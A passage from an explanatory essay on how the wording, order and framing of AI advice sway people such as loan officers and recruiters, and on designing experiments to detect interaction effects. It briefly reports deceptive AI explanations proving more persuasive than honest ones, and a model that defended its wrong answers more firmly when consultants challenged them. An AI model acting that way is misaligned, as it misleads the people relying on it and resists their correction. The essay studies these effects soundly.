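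According to Okoone, the benchmark panel had four members, and their view of an early-stage idea is still an opinion. A "false negative" therefore shows that an evaluator disagreed with the panel, but it doesn't show that the proposal would have succeeded.

#### Explanations compared with probabilities

An operator might catch more of an AI's mistakes if it gives its confidence in its answers instead of explaining them. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it explained its answers, and 37.5% of the time when it gave only its estimated probability of being right.

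The first version of the paper presented this as a paradox of persuasion. The researchers revised it in August 2026, reporting that the differences among the four kinds of help they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of help works best for every task.

Even if the gap is real, wording doesn't fully explain it. An operator who sees a probability of 55% has a reason to check the answer, whereas a language model can write equally fluent explanations for answers that deserve very different levels of confidence. The people who saw probabilities may have caught more mistakes because they could tell which answers to check.

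Fluency can also make false claims more persuasive. In a preregistered experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. Most workplace systems aren't designed to deceive, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often this happens in practice. But it does show that operators can't judge whether an explanation is accurate by how persuasive it is.

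#### What the rationale draws attention to

Two explanations for the same recommendation can also highlight different parts of the file. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender rather than information relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw the other explanations.

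Some people would rather not see the reasons behind an AI's prediction. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders with the help of an AI that predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that the AI had marked down women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial.

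A bank could therefore get more officers to read its explanations by describing them as financial, but those explanations might no longer alert officers to discrimination.

#### How far a good argument can move experts

Rationales can have an even larger effect when several answers are defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analysis decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

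The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. With random assignment, the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not necessarily a mistake in any one analysis. But a slight preference in a widely used model could push thousands of analyses in the same direction. The agent argued for its option in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from its arguments and how much from the convenience of accepting its proposal.

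### How the operator's question shapes the answer

Operators also frame the problem for the AI whenever they type a question. A loan officer with doubts about an applicant might ask, "What are the risks here?" The model lists three real risks, and the officer becomes more doubtful. A colleague who likes the same applicant asks, "What are this applicant's strengths?" and gets a list of three real strengths. Both officers now believe the AI has confirmed their view.

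Suppose the file contains three risks that each double the odds of default, and three strengths that each halve them. They cancel out, so an applicant who starts with a 10% chance of default still has a 10% chance. An officer who counts only the risks multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, and gets a 47% chance of default. An officer who counts only the strengths gets 1.4%.

These numbers are invented, but the error they illustrate is general. An officer who asks for risks will get some for almost any applicant, so the model finding three is weak evidence against this one. The officer should judge whether these risks are worse than usual, or ask for both sides. This loop can mislead someone even if every statement in it is true and the model has no tendency to flatter its users.

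#### When the model prefers to answer "no"

Even a neutral yes-or-no question can change an AI model's advice. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* in PNAS. They first compared language models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias.

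The researchers then distinguished this from a preference for the word "no" by changing what "no" meant. A person who has discovered a colleague's misconduct can ask either "Should I report it?", where "no" means keeping quiet, or "Should I keep quiet?", where "no" means reporting it.

| Tendency of the model | "Should I report it?" | "Should I keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes |
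| Prefers to answer "no" | No | No |

A model biased towards inaction advises silence however the question is worded. A model that tends to answer "no" advises silence when asked whether to report, and reporting when asked whether to stay silent. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could flip with the wording, whereas people did not show this bias. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

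The wording of a question affects whether the answer confirms the operator's view. If an officer inclined to decline a loan asks "Should I approve this?", the bias toward "no" makes the answer more likely to confirm their view. If the same officer asks "Should I decline this?", that bias makes the answer more likely to contradict it. The studies used moral dilemmas, so a test on loan applications might find a weaker effect, or none.

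#### Why arguing with the model may not help

When an operator suspects a problem and challenges a language model's answer, the response may be more persuasion instead of a correction. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at the Boston Consulting Group tried to validate a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the suggestions, the more strongly the model's responses supported its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

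*Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reports that people became more confident in an AI's answers after doing their own online research, even when the answers were wrong. One possible reason is that people search using the AI's terms and so find pages that support its answers. An operator could avoid this by searching for the best evidence against the answer, or by asking the reverse question in a new conversation.

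### Nudges and AI agents

A nudge changes how a choice looks, or how much effort it takes, without removing any options. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some of them had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This made them more likely to accept incorrect figures, presumably because accepting took less work. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

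AI agents can be more sensitive to nudges than people are. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models a game that people had already played. Players choose one of several baskets, each holding a hidden mix of prizes worth different numbers of points. They lose points for revealing the contents, so they have to decide how much to reveal before choosing.

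In half of the games, the system offered one basket as a default. This was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each prize was worth, so it was a sensible choice but not always the best.

| Average points | Without a default | With a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |

Random play earned 150 points and ideal play about 184. Four models, including the three in the table, averaged exactly the same score when offered the default, which suggests that they accepted it every time. The default erased the difference between a model that had played as well as people without it and two that had done worse than chance.

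The models gained from accepting the default because it was a good choice. If a shop made its most profitable product the default, an agent that always accepted it could cost its user money. The models remained sensitive to nudges even when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play. They are now several generations old, so the study shows what to test in current agents rather than how those agents behave.

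### Reversing the answer options for Jev

A more recent study, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), tested Jev, a model that returns a decision and a set of probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on them directly. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in autumn 2026. They used classic tests of human bias, wrote new versions of most of them, and reversed the order of the answer options.

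On the original disease problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses with the gain wording and in 97% of responses with the loss wording. Among people, the share choosing that option had dropped from 72% to 22%. Someone who looked only at Jev's choices would conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

The probabilities behind those choices changed much more. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. Jev's confidence scores imply that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% to about 60%. If a company's software acted on its own when the probability was 80% or higher and otherwise asked a person, it would act on its own under the gain wording but ask a person under the loss wording.

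In the researchers' new version of the problem, the loss wording had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of the risky option by about 11 percentage points. A designer who corrected for the first result would therefore make the bias in the new version worse.

The order of the options also had an effect, and the direction of that effect varied too. One test was to choose which was more probable: that a person had a certain job, or that they had the job and also belonged to an activist group. The second can't be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Another test was to choose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm overall.

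| Test | Better answer listed first | Better answer listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Job or job plus group, original version: average probability of the right answer | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| 30 further problems of this kind: share of right answers | 52.3% | 39.8% |
| Two programmes, new version: share choosing the one that prevented more harm | 65.6% | 99.6% |

Jev favoured the first answer in the job problems and the second in the choice of programmes. In two of the 30 further problems, reversing the order of the answers changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Always putting the safer option first would therefore not be a reliable fix.

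The confidence intervals for these results are narrow because the researchers asked the same question hundreds of times. The results are therefore precise for that question, but much less certain for other problems. The 30 further problems give better evidence of how Jev responds more generally, and its accuracy on them varied widely.

Other measurements from 2026 also conflict. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one test in which rotating the options did not change Jev's accuracy on general knowledge questions, and another in which a similar model, Laya, was substantially sensitive to order. Sensitivity to order may depend on how clear the right answer is, since order must have a larger effect to change a model's choice when the model strongly prefers one option.

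### A hiring recommendation from input to decision

Language models can show the same weakness when they compare two pieces of work. Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, with ChatGPT as the judge, they could make a weaker chatbot appear to beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by changing the order of the answers. Current models may do better, but a company can't assume that its own system does.

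Suppose a company asks a language model to recommend one of two finalists, Adams and Young. The database sends their files in alphabetical order, and nobody set it up that way to favour either candidate. Adams has more experience and Young has a better test score. The model rates them about equally and recommends whichever candidate's file it reads first.

The recruiter's screen shows "Recommended: Adams" and a rationale that cites Adams's experience. The recruiter checks Adams's file, finds that the claim is true, and makes the offer. If Young's file had come first, the model would have recommended Young and the rationale would have cited Young's test score, which would also have been true. Checking the rationale against the file can't reveal this bias, because the order of the files changed which true facts the rationale included.

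Over many decisions, the effect could be large. In 1,000 such pairs, the model might pick the same person in either order 800 times and whichever file comes first 200 times. If the files are shown in alphabetical order and the 800 clear cases divide evenly, candidates who come first in the alphabet would win 400 of those and all 200 close ones, for a total of 600 recommendations to the others' 400.

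When two candidates are equally good, the company loses nothing by hiring either, and no single recommendation is a mistake. But people with names late in the alphabet are at a disadvantage. Shuffling the files would make the close cases fair overall, but each result would still depend on chance, and the recruiter would still see a confident recommendation. Running each pair in both orders, as in a replay test, would identify the 200 close cases, and the screen could then show the recruiter that the model has no stable preference.

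## How the features combine, and the experiments that can show it

When a company changes the wording, order and number of options on its screens, whether one change helps can depend on the others. This section uses a single example, whose figures are all invented.

A bank's AI sometimes gives loan officers wrong advice, suggesting only loans that don't suit the applicant. The bank can show one suggested loan or three, either before or after officers record their own view. The table shows the share of wrong advice that officers accept.

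| | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| **One option** | 30% | 10% |
| **Three options** | 10% | 30% |

The bank currently shows officers one option, and they see the AI's view before giving their own. One team shows three options instead, and errors fall from 30% to 10%. Another team keeps the single option but asks officers for their own view first, and errors also fall to 10%. The bank then makes both changes, and errors return to 30%.

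This could happen even if officers behave normally. Those who see three suggestions before forming a view might compare them and notice the flaws. Those who record a view first have to study the file. But an officer who records a view and then sees three suggestions may find one that resembles it and take that as confirmation.

On average, officers accept 20% of wrong advice whether they see one option or three, and whether the AI or the person goes first, so both main effects are zero. Showing three options instead of one lowers that rate by 20 points when the AI goes first and raises it by 20 points when the person does. The interaction effect is the difference between these two changes, 40 points.

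Statistical software can summarize the same four numbers differently. If an analyst codes the current screen as 0 and each change as 1, the output lists −20 for three options, −20 for putting the person first, and +40 for the combination. Each −20 is the effect of making only that change to the current screen, not an average over all screens. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Andrew Gelman (2023) accepts both definitions of a main effect, as long as researchers say which one they mean.

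The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If the two improvements added up in percentage points, the error rate would fall from 30% to −10%, which is impossible. The bank might more sensibly expect each change to cut errors by two-thirds, leaving an error rate of 3.3%. That result would be an interaction in percentage points, because the second change would remove 6.7 points instead of 20, but not in proportional terms. The reversal in the bank's table is an interaction on either scale.

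### Testing one change at a time

In most behavioural experiments, researchers vary one or two things and keep the rest fixed. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) call this the one-at-a-time approach in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. They accept that it can show an effect exists, but argue that researchers can rarely combine the results, because each team fixes the other features differently and often doesn't document those choices.

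Suppose a second bank already asks its officers to judge first. It tests three options against one and finds that errors rise from 10% to 30%, the opposite of what the first bank found. Both results are correct, but a reviewer who averages them will conclude that option count makes no difference. If neither report mentions the order of judgement, the reviewer cannot tell why the results differ. More or larger experiments of the same kind would not help.

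Research on AI advice has the same gaps. Tsuchiya and Baba tested human-like advisers only in panels of three, so their null result doesn't show whether such an adviser would be more persuasive alone. In the sepsis experiment, the number of treatments changed along with the wording of the advice.

### How many decisions an interaction takes

Testing all four of the bank's screens together solves this problem, but it can take a lot of data. Suppose officers accept wrong advice 20% of the time on average. If each decision counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

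To estimate the main effect of order, the bank splits N decisions into two halves and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2). The variances add up to 4σ²/N, and the standard error is the square root of that:

main effect: 2σ/√N = 0.8/√N

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages, each from only a quarter of the decisions. Each has a variance of σ²/(N/4), the four add up to 16σ²/N, and the standard error is twice as large:

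interaction: 4σ/√N = 1.6/√N

At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true effect, so for 80% of them to pass that mark, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors gives the number of decisions:

- for a main effect of 5 points, N = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 2,000
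- for an interaction of 2.5 points, N = (2.8 × 1.6 / 0.025)² ≈ 32,000

Measuring the interaction takes 16 times as many decisions, because its standard error is twice as large and the effect is half as large. Each of these differences multiplies the number of decisions needed by four.

The doubled standard error follows from the algebra, but the halved effect is an assumption. Gelman considers it a reasonable starting point for a treatment that works in much the same way everywhere, and he also examines cases where the ratio is smaller. The table applies the same formula to the bank.

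| Effect of a change in one setting and in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Decisions needed to find the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 and 6.25 points | 5 | 2.5 | 32,000 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 points | 5 | 5 | 8,000 |
| 0 and 10 points | 5 | 10 | 2,000 |
| −5 and 5 points | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| −20 and 20 points (the bank's screens) | 0 | 40 | 125 |

So the bank could have found the problem with about 125 decisions spread over the four screens. It missed the problem because neither team tried the fourth screen.

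These are counts of decisions in which the advice is wrong. Researchers can plant wrong advice in an experiment, but a live system that is right 90% of the time has to handle 20,000 cases to produce 2,000 with wrong advice. The formula also assumes independent decisions. If each officer uses only one version of the screen for 20 decisions, and the correlation between one officer's decisions is 0.05, the bank needs nearly twice as many decisions. Having every officer use every version avoids most of that increase.

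#### What happens in a study that is too small

Suppose the bank runs 2,000 decisions, enough to detect the 5-point main effect, and then looks for the 2.5-point interaction in the same data. It has about a 10% chance of getting a significant result. In an earlier post with the same title, Gelman (2018) calculates that the significant estimates in such a study are on average more than three times the true effect. Here they would average about 8.6 points, so a bank that found one would probably believe it had discovered something important.

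Follow-up studies have a similar problem. Say a test with 100 people shows that wording changes approvals on a one-option screen, and the bank wants to show that wording makes no difference on a three-option screen. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates that if the first test had 80% power, a four-version test with the same number of people per version would have 51% power. That assumes the effect disappears on the three-option screen. If it only shrinks by 70%, the second test needs 800 people to reach 80% power.

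Data Colada also suggests why so many underpowered studies have reported interactions. Some researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant interaction. Others find a significant effect in one condition but not in the other, and conclude that the two effects differ. Suppose three options cut errors by 6 points when the AI goes first and by 4 when the person does, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the 6-point effect is significant. But the two effects differ by 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is no evidence of an interaction.

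### Designs for 24 versions

Most screens have more than two features to test. For example, a screen that can show one, two or three options, with two possible sources, two orders and two wordings, has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions.

#### Full factorial

A full factorial experiment tests all 24 versions. With 2,000 decisions, each version gets only about 83, but each order, each source and each wording gets 1,000. The same 2,000 decisions therefore estimate the main effects of order, source and wording as precisely as three separate experiments with 2,000 decisions each.

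Interactions are harder to test reliably than main effects. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* warns that a sample can be more than adequate for main effects and still too small for interactions, which are usually much smaller. There are also many interactions to test. Comparing 24 error rates allows 23 independent comparisons, five for main effects and 18 for interactions. If none of the 18 interactions is real and the bank tests each at the 5% level, it still has about a 60% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result.

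#### Fractional factorial

A fractional factorial experiment tests a balanced subset of the possible versions. Suppose the bank wants to test wording, option count and option order, which makes eight versions, but it can run only four. Suppose also that wording has no effect.

| Options | Order | Wording | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | AI first | "Nine in ten repay" | 30% |
| Three | AI first | "One in ten default" | 10% |
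| One | Person first | "One in ten default" | 10% |
| Three | Person first | "Nine in ten repay" | 30% |

Every setting appears twice in this selection, and every pair of settings from different features appears once, but the results can still mislead the bank. Officers accept 30% of wrong advice with the repayment wording and 10% with the default wording, so the bank would conclude that the repayment wording triples errors. The real cause is the interaction between option count and order. More data from these four versions couldn't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same results. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Testing the other four versions would distinguish them, because there the default wording would appear harmful instead.

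Larger fractions reduce this problem. With four features that have two settings each, the bank can choose eight of the 16 versions so that no main effect is aliased with a two-feature interaction. The two-feature interactions are then aliased with each other, so an apparent interaction between option count and order might really be one between source and wording. A fraction is therefore a good way to find out which features matter at all, provided the designer checks in advance which effects it can't separate.

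#### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, each person judges many cases, and a computer sets every feature of each case at random. Marketing researchers developed the method to study products, and political scientists now use it widely. The bank could randomise the option count, source, order and wording separately for each file, which would cover all 24 versions without a fixed schedule.

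Researchers usually summarise the results as main effects, which are zero for both option count and order in the bank's example. These effects also depend on the mix of screens in the experiment. If 90% of files show the AI's output first, the average effect of showing three options is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 20 = −16 points. If 10% do, it is +16 points. Officers behave identically in both experiments, so an average from one mix is a poor guide for a bank that uses another.

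Averaging over people can also hide differences between groups. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about the choices a self-driving car should make, varied nine features of each dilemma and collected more than 40 million decisions from volunteers. According to Almaatouq and colleagues, a preference for inaction was concentrated in Western cultures, which a single worldwide average would not have shown.

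An officer who has just had to form a view before seeing the AI's advice may do the same with the next file, even if the advice now comes first. Giving each officer a block of files in which the advice always comes at the same point would reduce this problem.

#### Adaptive allocation

In an adaptive experiment, the bank uses early results to choose which versions to test next. If it wants to find the best screen, it can send more files to the versions with the fewest errors so far, which also exposes fewer applicants to bad screens. But it will then have too little data on the bad versions to estimate an interaction well. If the bank wants to understand the features, it should instead send files to the versions whose results are hardest to predict.

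Pooling adaptive data over time can also make equally good versions look different. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and each gets 500 files in the first week, when officers make errors on 10%. By luck A does slightly better, so it gets 900 of the 1,000 files in the second week, when the cases are harder and officers make errors on 30%. Over the two weeks, the error rate is about 23% for A and 13% for B. Comparing the versions within each week would remove this false difference.

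#### Pooling information across versions

A statistical model can assume that the 24 error rates vary around a common average. It then moves each estimate towards that average, especially for versions with few decisions.

Suppose officers make errors on 32% of 83 decisions with one version, compared with 20% overall. With 83 decisions, chance alone produces a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. If the true error rates of the versions have a standard deviation of 3 points, the model gives this version's own result a weight of 3²/(3² + 4.4²), or about 0.32, and estimates its true rate at 24%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the weight is 0.84 and the estimate is 30%. The model can estimate this standard deviation from the data.

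The model shrinks its estimates of interactions, which guards against reporting a chance result as a discovery. But it also shrinks real interactions, especially one that affects only one of the 24 versions. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 doesn't generally apply to estimates of this kind.

Researchers can also pool separate experiments. In *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise*, Vandekerckhove argues that researchers should write their theories as likelihood functions, which give the probability of each possible result. Two experiments with different designs can then provide evidence about the same quantities.

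### Integrative experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues want researchers to plan for this from the start. They propose first listing every feature that might matter, including details of the task and the participants. Each possible experiment is then a point in a "design space". Researchers test a sample of these points, build a model that predicts the results, and check it against points they have not yet tested.

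Researchers have to sample because the number of possible experiments doubles with each added feature that has two settings. Eight such features make 256 possible experiments, 20 make more than a million, and 30 make more than a billion.

#### The first large test

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, applied the method to a game in which everyone gains if all contribute money, but each player is tempted to let the others pay. Researchers had argued for two decades about whether letting players punish one another helps. The experiment varied 14 features across 360 conditions and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people.

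Depending on the condition, punishment raised the group's earnings by up to 43% or lowered them by up to 44%. Most of the important features interacted. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether players could communicate. The researchers' models predicted the results of new experiments better than experts or members of the public did, which is hard to explain if the interactions were only noise.

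Communication was the most useful feature for predicting the results. The next most useful, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), was whether players had to opt in to or out of contributing, a framing that earlier research had mostly neglected. In the same release, Almaatouq warns against applying the results directly to real settings such as vaccination, and advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about. That caution applies at least as much to hospitals and banks.

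#### Objections

In a commentary published with the proposal, psychologist Maximilian Primbs and colleagues object that any list of features is only one of many possible lists. Anyone who dislikes the result can say the list left out the feature that mattered. Primbs and colleagues would rather have researchers meet beforehand to agree on the features, the measures and the smallest effect worth caring about. Otherwise, they argue, large samples will fill the literature with trivial effects, and many comparisons will add false ones. With a million decisions, the bank could usually detect a difference of a quarter of a percentage point, which might not justify redesigning a screen.

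Almaatouq and colleagues reply that such meetings are a promising way to choose the features, and that researchers can add or drop them as results come in. The two proposals are compatible, and agreeing on a smallest effect in advance would also let the bank calculate how many decisions it needs.

Musslick and co-authors worry that researchers will settle too soon on the kinds of experiment they already know. This is a danger in research on AI advice, where most experiments have shown people one recommendation at a time. A design space built from those experiments could omit systems in which several AI agents work for days before a person sees anything.

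In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues argue that researchers already have a realistic alternative, which is to sample situations from the environment they want to understand. An integrative experiment, by contrast, can include combinations that never occur in life. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that such combinations are worth testing if someone might build them. This is a strong answer for screens, since a designer can build all 24 versions. But the critics have the better argument about the cases shown on those screens, because a loan officer's reaction to unrealistic files may not carry over to real ones.

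Cost may be the largest obstacle. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a traditional research programme covering about 100 points costs tens of millions of dollars, nearly all of it for researchers' time, and that one integrative experiment could cover the same ground for about $2 million. The estimate depends on cheap participants. The physicians in the sepsis experiment made fewer than 1,400 decisions, and detecting the bank's 2.5-point interaction would take 32,000. With specialists, testing a few well-chosen combinations is more realistic than testing hundreds.

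### How common interactions are in human-AI decisions

There is no reliable figure for how often presentation features interact, partly because the largest reviews compare results between studies rather than interactions within them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

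Chance explains less than 10% of the variation in these results. The remaining variation would be expected if the effect of AI help depends on the circumstances, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and measures. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these characteristics overlap across studies, so their analysis can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific candidate in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 earlier studies, comparing the performance of people and AI together with the better of the two alone. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When people got both explanations and feedback, the two together did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval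 (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The interaction between explanations and feedback could be important, because explanations may help only people who can find out when they are misleading. But just 24 results came from conditions with both, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Finding strong evidence in one group of studies and weak evidence in another also doesn't directly test whether the groups differ. A single experiment with four groups (explanations only, feedback only, both, and neither) could test the interaction directly.

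Some experiments have crossed features directly. Wang and colleagues found that the order of an AI summary mattered more when the summary was negative, in a sample they had sized to detect a medium effect. Others have designs that could reveal interactions:

- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that crosses three kinds of explanation, including none, with right and wrong advice and with high and low AI certainty. It can therefore test whether an explanation that helps when the AI is right does harm when it is wrong.
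- *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) assigned 290 people to five conditions. Four of them come close to a two-by-two design, with no help, a recommendation, a tool for exploring the evidence, or both. With about 58 people in each, a comparison based on one score per person would reliably detect only a large interaction, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.
- Camuffo (2025), in *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, registered a trial with 12 groups that crosses the type of AI help with whether people develop one hypothesis or several, which is close to crossing option source with option count. The match isn't exact, because the specialised AI could generate hypotheses by itself only for people who were allowed several.

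None of the experiments in this or the earlier sections crossed all four features.

#### Whether most interactions are too small to matter

A sceptic can reply that designers should concentrate on main effects, because most reported interactions are small or fail to replicate. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies in 2015, 47% of the main effects were significant again, compared with 22% of the interactions.

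Low replication rates show that designers shouldn't trust a surprising interaction from one small study, but they are weaker evidence that interactions don't exist. If a real interaction is half the size of the main effect, a repeat study with only enough people to detect the main effect will miss the interaction about 90% of the time. In the punishment experiment, which was large enough to test for interactions properly, they were common and predictable, though that experiment used a game between people, not a decision with AI advice.

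A small interaction may not change the designer's choice. If asking officers to judge first cuts errors by 3.75 points on one screen and 6.25 on another, the bank should do it on both, and it loses little by never discovering the difference. It loses more by missing an interaction in which a change helps on one screen and harms on the other, but such interactions take far less data to find. If a change lowers errors by 5 points on one screen and raises them by 5 on the other, 2,000 decisions divided among all four versions give the bank an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. It would need the same number to detect a 5-point main effect.

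## Why the person deciding does not notice

A loan officer who reads "nine in ten repay" never learns what they would have decided after reading "one in ten default", so even perfect introspection couldn't reveal the effect of the wording. Rereading the file with the other wording doesn't help much, because by then the officer knows the case and has taken a position.

An officer who denies that the wording affected a particular decision will also usually be right. Suppose officers would approve 50 of 100 files with the default wording and 58 of the same files with the repayment wording, which never turns an approval into a refusal. With the repayment wording, the bank makes eight loans that it would otherwise have refused, but an officer who says of every approval that the wording made no difference is right about 50 of the 58, or 86%. The eight extra loans were probably close cases, which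 an officer expects to find difficult whichever wording the screen shows.

The officer may not know what to be suspicious of. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) points out that users can't see an AI's choice when the interface hides information because of that choice and doesn't tell them. A user can see and delete junk mail that a spam filter lets through, but gets no sign that the filter has hidden a wanted message. People can also overlook a choice because it looks inevitable or because the system always makes the same one. An officer who has only ever seen one recommendation per file may never consider that a designer chose to show just one.

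### How people explain their own judgements

People can know about every feature of a situation and still be wrong about which ones affected them. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) made the classic case for this. In its best-known example, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

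In another study, 60 students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments. Some first learned how one participant had behaved, which could act as an anchor. The anchor's effect ranged from none to huge, but students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read a passage from a novel, and the researchers removed a description of a messy crib from some copies. The removal made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

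Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements using general theories about what causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. Such explanations are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. An applicant's missed payments are both, so a loan officer can probably report their influence correctly. The officer is less likely to report the influence of the order of items on the screen, which is usually neither noticeable nor plausible.

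The researchers admitted picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it.

#### Criticism of the stocking study

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have explained themselves correctly. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, the shopper will always end up with the last one. This shopper would be comparing quality, as the shoppers said they were, and position would matter only because it determined the order of the comparisons.

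By the same reasoning, someone who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not unconsciously chosen it because of the day of the week. To show an unconscious influence, the researchers would have had to ask whether people compared the pairs in sequence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that the usual reading of the study confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

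This dispute matters for theories of the mind, but less for finding bias. Even if the critics are right, a shopper who truthfully says "I compared the quality" doesn't know that a different arrangement would have led them to choose a different pair. An officer's account of their reasons could also be true and still leave out an order effect.

#### When people do know how they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence that people have some insight. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

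The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of another person's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, did worse than the people who had made those choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own behaviour no better than outsiders can.

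About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 after excluding those people. The researchers had also told participants at the start to attend to how they chose, and a busy loan officer may not attend to this.

The attributes in these studies were facts about the options, such as the size of a home. The studies did not test whether people could report the influence of wording or order. A person may know that they cared more about location than size without knowing that they favoured whichever home came second.

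### Choice blindness

People sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first study of this "choice blindness" in 2005. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In most of the other swapped trials, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

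*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, as raters do when companies train language models on human preferences. The researchers swapped their choice in 200 trials. Some participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, but even they had missed most of the swaps when they happened, and nine of them had not caught any.

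However, people may register more than they report. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have been too polite to object, while others may have claimed to have noticed only because the question revealed the swap. In the study of AI answers, some people who hadn't reported a swap also gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

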